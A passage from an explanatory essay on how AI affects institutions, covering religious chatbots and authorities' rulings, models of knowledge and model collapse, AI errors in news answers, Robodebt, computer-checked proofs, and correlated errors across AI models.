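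Some models, mainly open-source ones, have invented Quranic verses to support their answers, according to earlier research cited in *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (2026). These inventions are fairly easy to catch because the Quran's text is fixed, and software can compare a supposed verse with all of it. Missing sources cause more trouble. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) reports that fabrication was considerably rarer than hadiths with no book or number, unnamed scholars and disputed opinions stated too confidently. A reader who is told only that "the Prophet said" something can't look up the narrators to tell a sound report from one that scholars rejected long ago.

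Abdelaal and colleagues also found that models favour different schools of Islamic law. The schools disagree about everyday matters. The Shafi'i school, for example, requires a man who touches his wife's bare skin to wash again before he prays, but the Hanafi school does not. If a chatbot gives him one answer without naming the school, he may not know that another school answers differently.

### Believers who ask

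Most Americans don't yet take questions about scripture to AI. In January 2026 NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,649 adults for the American Bible Society. K-LOVE's *New Data* (2026) reports that 58 per cent used AI at least a few times a year, but 81 per cent of those users never sought biblical insight from it. This means about 11 per cent of all adults had sought it. Only 14 per cent agreed that AI could help them understand the Bible.

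Committed Christians are more open to spiritual guidance from AI. In late 2025 the polling company Barna surveyed 1,514 American adults and, separately, 442 Protestant pastors. Barna reports that about a third of practising Christians had asked AI for spiritual guidance or about the Bible in the past month. In Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026), 34 per cent of practising Christians agreed that AI's spiritual advice was as trustworthy as a pastor's, while 60 per cent disagreed. 83 per cent worried that AI would misinterpret scripture. Barna did the research with Gloo, a company that sells technology to churches, and drew its respondents from online quotas. NORC's sample is a better guide to the country as a whole.

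When Christians disagree about a Bible passage, most pastors want AI to present all the major interpretations without choosing between them. Barna's *How AI Is Shaping Bible Interpretation* puts the share at 60 per cent of pastors, compared with 26 per cent of practising Christians. Another 26 per cent of practising Christians want AI to name the best interpretation, as do one in ten pastors.

Figures for other religions are much weaker. In an informal 2025 survey by Ruth Tsuria of Seton Hall University, 94 per cent of ultra-Orthodox respondents in the United States used AI at least weekly, and two-thirds asked it about Jewish law, according to NEWSru.co.il's *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ*. Some ultra-Orthodox leaders forbid AI altogether, and one Hasidic group, Skver, has called it a window into heresy. The survey may well have missed people who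 avoid the internet, but it suggests that such bans have limits.

### Robot preachers

In *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023), Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues reported early experiments on whether believers respond differently when a machine delivers the message. At a Buddhist temple in Kyoto, they compared visitors who had heard a sermon from Mindar, a robot, with visitors who had heard a human priest. Mindar's audience found the preacher less credible and donated less. Visitors had not been assigned to the two sermons at random, so the groups could have differed to begin with. The researchers therefore ran a randomised experiment at a Taoist temple in Singapore and found a similar result.

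In a third experiment, American Christians who read a sermon online found it less credible if the researchers attributed it to an AI program. One explanation is that listeners look for signs that a preacher believes the message, such as sacrifices made for it, and a machine has nothing to sacrifice.

These experiments measured reactions to an openly artificial preacher before most people had much experience with chatbots. Later surveys offer some hints, though they don't replicate the experiments. K-LOVE reports that opposition to clergy using AI to help develop sermons fell from 37 to 32 per cent between 2024 and 2026, mostly because more people were unsure or neutral. Adults in Generation Z, the youngest group, disapproved most. Yet 39 per cent of Generation Z told Barna that AI's spiritual advice was as trustworthy as a pastor's, a higher share than among all adults. They may expect a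 preacher to speak from personal conviction but want something else from private advice, though the surveys didn't test that explanation.

### Who runs the chatbots

By 2023 there were apps for chatting with Moses, Jesus and Judas, according to Christianity Today. Some newer projects have closer ties to religious organisations. In 2025 representatives of the Hasidic movement Chabad asked Moshe Koppel, who heads the nonprofit Dicta, to build a chatbot based on Jewish sources. The chatbot, Rav Dicta, uses rabbinic literature to answer questions. Koppel told reporters that it was mainly for study and should not replace a living rabbi.

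Sefaria, a free online library of Jewish texts with more than a million monthly users, won't build a bot like the one that used Maimonides' writings to answer questions about stem cells. Its chief product officer told eJewishPhilanthropy that he recoiled from that bot, as reported in *As AI spreads, Jewish groups grapple with what it means*. But Sefaria does use AI to translate. Claude 3.7 drafted an English version of an early seventeenth-century Torah commentary, and a rabbi then checked it line by line. The project took about six months instead of the expected 18.

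Governments have experimented with using AI to issue fatwas. Pimentel, in *Chat GPMufti*, describes Virtual Ifta, which Dubai's Islamic affairs department set up in 2019. The service was unusual because a public religious authority backed the machine's answers. The government discontinued it within two years as official priorities shifted towards business uses of AI, so the closure is little evidence of whether believers would have accepted the service. Egypt announced its own AI-enhanced fatwa project in 2020.

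### What religious bodies allow

Egypt's fatwa authority, Dar Al-Ifta, rules in *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas* that it is impermissible to rely on AI for a fatwa. In January 2026 it also forbade relying independently or entirely on AI to interpret the Quran, according to Aaj News' *Egypt's Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026). But Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir 'Ayyad, recommends AI in *Resolving Family Issues* for finding sources, comparing scholars' opinions and preparing questions for a mufti. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) permits AI by default, subject to six conditions that include honesty and proper documentation.

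Catholic statements deal more with what AI is. *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note from two Vatican departments, describes AI as fallible and warns that substituting it for God would be idolatry. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026) carries more authority because a pope issued it as part of the Church's social teaching, according to a commentary also titled *Magnifica Humanitas*. Leo wrote that AI systems have no moral conscience and "do not understand what they produce" (quoted in Engadget's *Pope Leo calls for AI to serve humanity and not concentrate power*).

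In February 2026 Pope Leo told priests not to write their sermons with ChatGPT, according to Big Technology's *The Pope Takes On AI*, but the same month the Vatican began offering AI translation to people attending Mass. A sermon is supposed to be the priest's own reflection on the text, and a translation passes on what he said.

Religious authorities give two kinds of reasons for refusing AI a larger role, and better models would weaken only the first, which is that AI is unreliable. Dar al-Ifta relies heavily on this reason, warning that answers may be wrong or contradictory and that no current application matches a qualified scholar's flexibility, though a future model might. Rabbi Aharon Harel, who heads an Israeli yeshiva, has also seen AI cite rabbinic rulings that don't exist. But he adds that even an AI that no longer lied would lack reverence for Heaven, including the fear of leading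 a questioner astray (Israel National News' *ChatGPT and the Shulchan Aruch*). An essay excerpted in Mosaic's *Can Artificial Intelligence Render Decisions of Jewish Law?* (2023) goes further, arguing that only someone bound by the covenant can create a reality in Jewish law by ruling on it, a requirement that no improvement in accuracy could satisfy.

The people making these arguments have their own authority to protect, so their arguments are weak evidence of what believers will do. *Artificial Intelligence can Imitate Rabbinic Rulings*, from the Israeli rabbinic organisation Tzohar, argues that an AI's rulings will have no force in Jewish law if observant Jews accept that only a qualified rabbi can rule. That condition matters because communities could change their minds.

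### Lookups and rulings

An example from eJewishPhilanthropy shows how close looking up a religious text can come to getting a ruling. A cook who keeps kosher dips a dairy spoon into a meat saucepan that holds only hot vegetables. If she asks a chatbot which passages apply and takes them to her rabbi, the AI has assisted her. If she follows the chatbot's answer without asking him, she has delegated the decision to it, and no one else needs to know. The chatbot would displace the rabbi only if her community treated its answer as settling the matter, so that a guest who doubted the saucepan was still kosher would accept that answer as he would a rabbi's.

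No religious body is known to have gone that far. Surveys cover whether people consult AI and trust it, not what they do afterwards, so they can't show how often people take the second course. 'Ayyad worries about spouses who act at once on an AI answer that their marriage is invalid or that their divorce has taken effect. Such an answer can break up a family even if no mufti or court would recognise it.

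Harari's prediction seems most plausible where believers already choose their own interpreters. A Protestant reading the Bible needs nobody's permission to prefer a chatbot's commentary, and a Muslim can ignore a fatwa and ask elsewhere. The prediction is least plausible for Catholic doctrine, which a chatbot could affect only by influencing the people who define it.

Clergy also use AI in their work. Barna reports that 41 per cent of pastors use AI to prepare for Bible study. Harel asks what is left of a rabbi's work if the rabbi only passes on the machine's answers. When he recently received a question he could not find in the standard code of Jewish law, he used AI for a first lead, then studied earlier and later authorities and consulted another rabbi. If he had skipped the study and consultation, the person who asked might not have noticed.

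## Whether reliance on AI weakens the correction of errors

Rabbi Harel checked a lead from an AI before he answered, and many institutions depend on people making such checks. Harari judges institutions largely by how well they correct themselves. AI could weaken these checks if people who rely on it stop learning what they need to recognise an error. Economists have modelled how that might happen. The evidence from practice is mixed, partly because AI also finds many errors that people missed.

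### Knowledge as a by-product

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) begins by distinguishing general knowledge from context-specific knowledge. A doctor's understanding of how infections spread is general and shared with other doctors, while her knowledge of one patient's symptoms is context-specific. Good decisions need both, and in the model, context-specific knowledge is useless to someone who has no general knowledge.

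The effort people put into solving their own problems also produces knowledge that others can use. A programmer who posts her solution to a rare fault did the work to get her own system running, and nobody pays her for the benefit to others. If an AI agent fixes the fault for her, she has less reason to investigate such faults herself, and less new knowledge reaches everyone else.

The model measures the stock of general knowledge, X, by how precise people's shared picture of the world is. (Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so a higher X means less uncertainty.) Let e be each person's effort, I the number of people who pool what they learn, g the amount that a unit of effort adds to shared knowledge, and D the variance of the changes in the world from one period to the next. Then

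1/X(next) = 1/(X + g × I × e) + D.

Effort adds to the stock of knowledge, and then some of it goes out of date as the world changes. In an invented example, D is 0.1 and people's efforts add 5 in each period. A stock of 5 then stays at 5, because 1/(5 + 5) + 0.1 = 1/5. If AI leads people to cut their contribution to 1, the stock drops to 3.75 in the next period and eventually settles at about 2.7.

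In the full model it would fall further, because people's effort also depends on X. A doctor who has forgotten her physiology gains little from examining a patient closely, so she examines patients less closely and learns even less. Knowledge collapse is the end of this spiral, a long-run state in which people have stopped producing the shared knowledge that they and AI depend on.

Whether the spiral can reach zero depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1 per cent. The critical value is 4. When X is tiny, changes in the world destroy about D × X² of it each period. The reward for effort is then proportional to the square root of X, so effort is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, that power is above 2, so as X falls, effort shrinks faster than the losses it has to replace.

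With an elasticity below 4, the stock always recovers to some positive level, although more accurate AI lowers that level. Above 4, a society ends up with a large stock if it starts above a tipping point and with none if it starts below. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy the stock falls to zero wherever it starts. The AI's advice about individual cases stays accurate throughout, but people no longer know enough to use it.

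Pooling works in the opposite direction. When more people share what they learn, the stock of knowledge rises, people are better off, and society can tolerate more accurate AI without collapsing. But in large pools, the accuracy society can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of the number of people, so doubling it requires squaring that number, for example from a thousand to a million.

Acemoglu and colleagues also show that a regulator could help by deliberately making AI's advice less accurate. If knowledge had already fallen too far, the regulator would suppress the advice completely until knowledge recovered, then allow it up to a fixed accuracy. The right limit would be hard to set. Where collapse is possible and the pool is very large, the best accuracy under their formulas is more than 80 per cent of the accuracy that causes collapse, and nobody knows how to measure either one.

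### Objections to the collapse model

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, find the mechanism plausible but think popular summaries have presented a conditional result as a firm prediction. Collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which nobody has measured. An elasticity above 4 means that when the reward for effort falls by a tenth, people cut their effort by more than a third. Doctors and lawyers probably respond less than that, because they also want to keep their licences and reputations and avoid lawsuits. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves say that requiring a minimum number of years of medical training makes effort less elastic.

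The falling number of questions on Stack Overflow fits the model, but programmers may be reasoning just as much in private chats and company documents. They may also spend the time they save on harder problems, and some of what they learn could become public. Kallel and El Louadi therefore consider the overall effect on shared knowledge undetermined.

They also object that AI can produce general knowledge itself. Their main example is AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 make the point much stronger. The original paper allows for this in an extension where AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge in every period. This keeps the stock of general knowledge from reaching zero, though it still falls as AI's advice gets more accurate. Kallel and El Louadi instead let AI's contribution grow as AI improves, so better AI can increase the stock.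 Their version seems closer to what has happened in mathematics, where AI's ability to produce new results has grown along with its ability to answer questions.

Kallel and El Louadi's remaining objections are weaker or more practical. They argue that the model's fixed categories leave no room for new skills, such as judging an AI's output. They also argue that people have feared new ways of handling knowledge since Plato's Socrates warned that writing would make learners forgetful, and that those fears mostly proved wrong. They concede that AI may be different, because it can replace reasoning as well as remembering. Finally, they doubt that any company would deliberately make its product less accurate, so they prefer to improve pooling.

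In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that everyone in the model is the same, whereas in real societies some people's main work is keeping up general knowledge and passing it on. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who in many societies use skills acquired over decades to help their families. People who maintain general knowledge in this way don't do it for the private reward that AI takes away, so they may continue when others stop.

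Even a few dedicated experts make a large difference in the equation. Suppose everyone else stops contributing and these experts add 0.5 per period, a tenth of the original 5. The stock then settles at 2, because 1/(2 + 0.5) + 0.1 = 1/2. That is 40 per cent of its original level, a serious loss but far from collapse. The objection assumes, however, that beginners still get the practice they need to become experts.

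### When AI learns from the people it advises

Shared knowledge can also go wrong because of how a society combines what people know. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) examine this in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* using the DeGroot model, in which people repeatedly replace their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates around them. Each person starts with one equally good piece of evidence, so the best possible estimate is the plain average of all the evidence. The learning gap is the distance between that average and the estimate people eventually agree on.

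If a majority is twice the size of a minority, and links within a group are four times as likely as links between groups, the majority gives a ninth of its attention to the minority, while the minority gives a third of its attention to the majority. The majority then has three-quarters of the influence, although it holds only two-thirds of the evidence. If its evidence averages 60 and the minority's averages 30, the best answer is 50, but people settle on 52.5.

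Now add an AI system that trains on people's estimates and reports its own. In each period,

new AI output = r × old AI output + (1 − r) × weighted average of people's estimates,

and everyone mixes the AI's output into their own estimate. A low r means that the AI updates quickly. The weights reflect how much each group counts in the training data. In this example, giving the majority more than 80 per cent of the weight always makes the learning gap worse. Favouring the minority can reduce the gap, but it can also overcorrect. When people rely on the AI only a little, it helps only in moderately segregated societies.

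An AI developer won't know exactly how segregated a society is or which groups will use the system most. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask whether any range of training weights would reduce the learning gap across a set of possible societies. Such a range exists if the AI updates slowly enough, but not if it updates too quickly, because it then closely copies current opinion, which already overcounts the majority and includes the AI's earlier output. The theorem requires the set to include very segregated societies. In the example, some of them must have links within groups that are more than 40 times as likely as links between groups.

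In this model the truth never changes, so slow updating has no downside. That assumption is unrealistic for news. An AI that updated once a year would avoid most of the feedback, but it could not report election results on the night of the vote.

Separate local systems do better than a single global one in the paper's comparison. Each group has first-hand evidence about one topic, and each local system trains only on the informed group's beliefs about that topic. A local newspaper or a professional body works a little like this. Local systems reduce the learning gap on both topics, and replacing them with a global system widens it on at least one. This result follows partly from the assumption that the local systems learn from the right people. In practice, someone has to choose those people and may choose wrongly.

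People in this model never look for new evidence or reject a false claim. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, add checking. In each round, people catch a share d of the errors in circulation, and sharing multiplies errors by a factor k. A share m of people's information comes from an AI that retrains partly on what people believe. If nobody filters the AI's output, the paper's equations imply that errors die out only when

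(1 − d) × (k(1 − m) + m) < 1.

Suppose sharing multiplies errors by 1.5 and 30 per cent of information comes from AI. If people catch 20 per cent of errors, the left-hand side is 1.08 and errors keep growing. If they catch 30 per cent, it is about 0.95 and errors fade. A modest change in checking can therefore determine the outcome. In these equations, errors can grow only if k is above 1, so AI can keep a rumour going only if people are also amplifying it. How heavily the AI retrains on public opinion affects how fast errors grow or fade, but not which of the two happens.

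### Model collapse

AI systems can lose information even without human involvement. Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. The simplest case is a normal distribution, or bell curve. Someone could measure the heights of 100 people, calculate the mean and variance, and use a computer to draw 100 invented heights from the bell curve with those values. They would then discard the real heights, fit a new curve to the invented ones, and repeat.

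Each refit makes the curve a little narrower on average. A sample's points lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the mean of the curve they came from, so the expected variance of a sample of n points is (n − 1)/n times the curve's variance. With 100 points, each round multiplies the expected variance by 0.99, so after 100 rounds it is about 37 per cent of the original. Very tall and very short people are then much rarer in the data, although real people's heights haven't changed.

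Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead of n to remove this bias. The expected variance then stays constant, but *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the variance in each run still shrinks towards zero. A few runs with very large variances keep the average up while most runs collapse. Collapse takes time roughly proportional to the sample size, so it could take very long for a model trained on billions of words.

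Rare items disappear first. If a word occurs once in a long text and a computer generates an equally long text by drawing words at the same frequencies, the word has a 37 per cent chance of being missing. If each later round generates a new text from the previous one in the same way, a missing word can't return. A word that occurs 100 times has a less than 1 in 20,000 chance of disappearing within ten rounds, according to a bound from Suresh and colleagues.

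Keeping the original data limits the loss of variance. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, prove that if each round adds to the old data instead of replacing it, the expected variance never falls below 1 − 2/n of the original, where n is the number of data points. For 100 points, the lower bound is 98 per cent.

This works because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total. If the batches are equal in size, the second makes up half of the data when it arrives, the third makes up a third, and so on. The random error that a batch adds to the estimated mean depends on the square of its share, and the sum of these squares, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds about 1.64. When each batch replaces the last, every batch is all of the data, so its share is always 1 and the errors add up without limit.

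Turgeman and Tirer also show that adding any fixed share of fresh real data in every round eventually brings the estimates back to the truth, even if the training process can't separate real data from generated data. The estimates recover more slowly when more than half of each new batch is generated, so detecting AI text is still useful.

Experiments with small language models give similar results. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained successive models on simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the earlier ones, the next model predicted real test stories less well, and after several rounds some of the output was nonsense. When each model's stories were added to the earlier ones, predictions stayed as good or improved. But image models' errors rose slowly even when the data accumulated, and the faces they generated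 lost details such as glasses.

Companies can avoid the most dramatic kind of model collapse by keeping archives of old text. By one estimate, about a quarter of web pages contain AI text, which leaves plenty of human writing to add. But an archive has no record of what changed after people compiled it. An AI model trained on every medical journal up to 2026 will have no information about a disease that appears in 2030 unless someone examines the patients and records the results. Knowledge collapse would reduce the supply of these new observations, so it is harder to prevent than model collapse.

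### Errors in news answers

AI assistants often make mistakes when they answer questions about recent news. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Of all the answers, 31 per cent had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20 per cent had major accuracy problems. ChatGPT, for example, named Francis as the current pope after he had died.

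The 45 per cent figure overstates how often the assistants got facts wrong, because it also counts sourcing problems and missing context. The journalists work for organisations that compete with chatbots for audiences, and they did not grade ordinary news articles in the same way. The assistants may also have improved since the test in mid-2025. The figures depend heavily on the product and the date. The BBC had found significant problems in 51 per cent of answers in a smaller test a few months earlier, and Gemini did much worse than the others in the later test.

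The sourcing problems matter most for correcting errors. A reader who doubts an answer can open the cited source, but this doesn't help if the link doesn't work or the source doesn't support the claim. Only about a third of people say they consistently click through to sources. When a newspaper makes a mistake, any reader can complain, and the paper can publish a correction for everyone who saw the article. A chatbot's mistake may appear in only one private conversation, where nobody else can notice it.

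Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that such quiet failures are especially dangerous because they "degrade correction" by weakening the people and institutions that would have caught the errors. People who keep getting satisfactory answers rely on AI more and more, and serious failures may be too rare to make them more careful. Suppose one answer in 50 is seriously wrong and a user checks one answer in 20. On average, she will find only one of the 20 serious errors in every 1,000 answers. The paper offers a framework and no new data, so it can't show how common this is.

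### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no machine learning, shows how an automated error can persist for years even when individual victims get it corrected in their own cases. From 2015, the government compared the incomes that benefit recipients had reported every two weeks with the annual incomes in their tax records. When the two didn't match and the recipient provided no further evidence, software divided the annual income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt.

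Many people on benefits earn different amounts from one fortnight to the next. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income for the other half. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so it looks as if she hid A$1,000 in each fortnight she was out of work. To disprove the debt, she might have had to find payslips from years earlier.

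Before the scheme, officials who noticed a mismatch often asked employers for pay records. The new system left that work to the recipients, which let the government increase its checks from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The department had legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. His rulings each cancelled one person's debt but left the method in place. The government did not appeal against them, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level.

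The correction came from outside the department. Victoria Legal Aid helped Deanna Amato take her case to the Federal Court, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. A judge approving a class action settlement in 2021 found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. The 2023 *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme described the scheme as neither fair nor legal.

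Better software alone would not have fixed this, because people in the department continued using the method despite having reason to think it was unlawful. Automation made the harm much larger by applying the method to far more people than officials could have investigated. Robodebt is also another reason to distrust appeal figures, because an appeal improves the institution only if someone uses it to change the rule that caused the error.

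### Proofs that a computer can check

AI has improved error correction most clearly in mathematics. The proof-checking language Lean uses a small program called the kernel to reject any proof with a step that doesn't follow, however convincing the proof looks. The kernel applies the same check whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and whether or not the author understood it. AI has made this checking much more practical by speeding up the translation of ordinary proofs into Lean, which used to take experts months or years.

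People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Suppose someone wants to prove a claim about every whole number but accidentally writes a condition that only the number 2 satisfies. Lean could accept a correct proof of that much easier claim. Experts can concentrate on checking the statement and its definitions, which is usually far less work than reading a proof of hundreds of pages.

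On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, an example of AI producing results faster than people can read them. Retraction Watch, a news site that follows corrections in science, reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that the company withdrew the three because of a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse). A one-day withdrawal is very fast for science, where retractions often take years.

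Three of the 722 papers were withdrawn, or about 0.4 per cent, but that counts only the errors people had found after a day. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in November that about 45 per cent of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check. People would have to check the remaining 400 or so by reading them or translating them into Lean. At a week per paper, this would take one expert about eight years. AI can do much of the translation, so the delay may be far shorter, but only if somebody chooses to do it for results that few people care about.

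These results fit one part of the collapse model well. Acemoglu and colleagues treat fields where claims can be checked mechanically as less fragile, because AI can create new knowledge there and test it without waiting for people. They expect more trouble where checking is slow or expensive, as it is in history.

### Finding errors faster than fixing them

Software falls between mathematics and history in how easily errors can be corrected. A test can often confirm that a security flaw is real, but someone then has to fix the program without breaking anything else and persuade users to install the new version. By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase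 to AI.

Most of those flaws existed before anyone recorded them, so the increase is partly good news. Attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, and that share has hardly changed. But if the number of recorded flaws doubles and the share stays the same, attackers exploit about twice as many.

Repairs haven't kept up with the software flaws that AI helps to find. Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws found with its AI's help. VulnCheck counted 217 that the ledger marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4 per cent of these had a recorded fix. The true share could be higher, because some of the reports were probably recent and a maintainer may fix a flaw before the ledger shows it. However, volunteers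 maintain a lot of widely used software, and they don't get more time to fix flaws when an AI sends them hundreds of reports.

An unfixed flaw is also more dangerous when attackers can use AI to find it. AI can write fixes as well as report flaws, which should help, but a maintainer still has to decide whether to trust a change to software that millions of people use. If she accepts fixes without reading them, she clears the backlog but removes a check against bad changes.

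Scientists describe a similar backlog. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Respondents said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up the early stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

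These are scientists' own estimates, and Google sells AI, so the hours saved deserve some caution. The growing backlog is a little more credible because it is less flattering for an AI company to publish. An untested hypothesis is harmless as long as everyone treats it as untested, but a laboratory under pressure to publish may skip the test, or another AI may read the hypothesis in a paper and repeat it as a finding. Scientists could do a good deal of checking in seven hours a week, but universities and funders mostly reward new results, as they did long before AI.

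## Whether shared dependence makes institutions fragile

A check works best when the checker makes different mistakes from whoever did the work. If a benefits office and the tribunal that hears its appeals rely on the same AI model, a wrong decision may look right to both. Mistakes that different decision-makers or models make on the same cases are called correlated errors. Monoculture, a term borrowed from farming, means that many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar systems.

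Institutions that share AI models can fail together in four main ways. The models may make the same mistake everywhere, a mistake may spread from one system to another, the service may stop, or staff may lose the skills to manage without it.

### Nine reviewers and one model

Suppose nine reviewers vote on each case, and each of them errs 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least five err on the same case. Writing C(9, k) for the number of ways to pick k reviewers out of nine, the probability is

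the sum, for k from 5 to 9, of C(9, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0009.

If nine reviewers each err independently in 10 per cent of cases, the majority is wrong in about 9 cases out of 10,000. If all nine instead adopt the answer of one model that errs in 10 per cent of cases, the majority is wrong in 1,000 out of 10,000, although no single reviewer has become less accurate.

Real reviewers' mistakes are partly shared and partly independent. If all nine reviewers get the same 5 per cent of cases wrong, and make their other mistakes independently, the majority is wrong about 5 per cent of the time. Adding another 90 reviewers with the same weakness wouldn't bring the error rate below 5 per cent.

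Few institutions have nine people review the same case. Replacing one official who errs 10 per cent of the time with a model that does the same leaves the number of first-round errors unchanged, but appeals correct fewer of those errors if the reviewer relies on the same model. Out of 100 people with valid claims, either the official or the model would wrongly refuse 10. If all 10 appeal to a tribunal that has the same error rate but errs independently, about one loses again, whereas all 10 do if the tribunal follows the same model.

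### Two firms and one ranking

A shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even when it is more accurate than the people it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this with a model of hiring. Two firms each want one employee. They choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its own list. A firm can get its list from a human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or from an algorithm that gives both firms the same list. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second must hire the algorithm's second choice. An independent human evaluator might have spotted a good candidate whom the algorithm had underrated.

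In a worked example, three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Rankings follow the Mallows model, one of the ranking models the paper covers, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Human evaluators rank the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm 60 per cent. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

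| | Other firm uses a human | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both use it, and both end up with 6.18 instead of 6.21.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly natural conditions, an algorithm with this effect exists for any level of human accuracy. One condition is that when two equally accurate lists disagree about who is best, each list's top name is still better on average than its second. The other is that the firm choosing second does better when the first firm chooses less accurately.

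Under the theorem, a better algorithm need not do harm. In the example the loss is about half a per cent, and it disappears once the algorithm puts the best candidate first more than about 61 per cent of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes, for a related hiring market, that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. But if a shared list wrongly puts a candidate last, every firm that uses the list will turn her down, and a measure of overall welfare doesn't show what happens to her.

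### How alike models' mistakes are

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so using several of them protects institutions less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, the two picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

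Random picking is an easy baseline to exceed because many questions have one tempting wrong answer, which people would choose too. These figures therefore don't show that models share more errors than people do.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs. Up to 20 firms each ranked the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants randomly and independently, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent, would get no interview. If all 20 used the same language model, 75 per cent would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those people were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not all of these rejections were errors.

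Asking many models and taking the majority answer can be worse than asking one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5. For 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, so they often outvoted the models that were right.

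A group of models is limited by how often they all fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them missed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2 per cent, so no method of choosing among their answers could score above 94.8 per cent. With so few problems, the true rate of shared failure could be from 3 to 8 per cent, and later models may solve some of the 17.

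Chen also proves that comparing models two at a time can't reveal this limit. For example, two offices might each have three reviewers and four equally common kinds of case. In the first office, one kind fools all three reviewers and each of the other kinds fools a different reviewer. In the second, one kind fools nobody and each of the others fools a different pair. In both offices, each reviewer errs half the time and any two err together a quarter of the time. But all three err together a quarter of the time in the first office and never in the second.

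AI models' forecasts of world events also look highly correlated, though the best-known figure is inflated. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared three older models on 568 yes-or-no questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. Part of this correlation comes from how Spiro measures error, which is the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Two sensible forecasters who both give an event a 60 per cent chance will both be off by 0.4 if it happens and by 0.6 if it doesn't, so their errors will be correlated even if neither is biased.

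The errors reach society only if people adopt them. Spiro checked whether forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved towards the models' answers after ChatGPT came out. They did, but no more than one would expect from people learning the truth over time. The test could easily have missed a small effect, and Metaculus users are unusually skilled forecasters, who have less reason than most people to defer to a chatbot.

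### Right once and right every time

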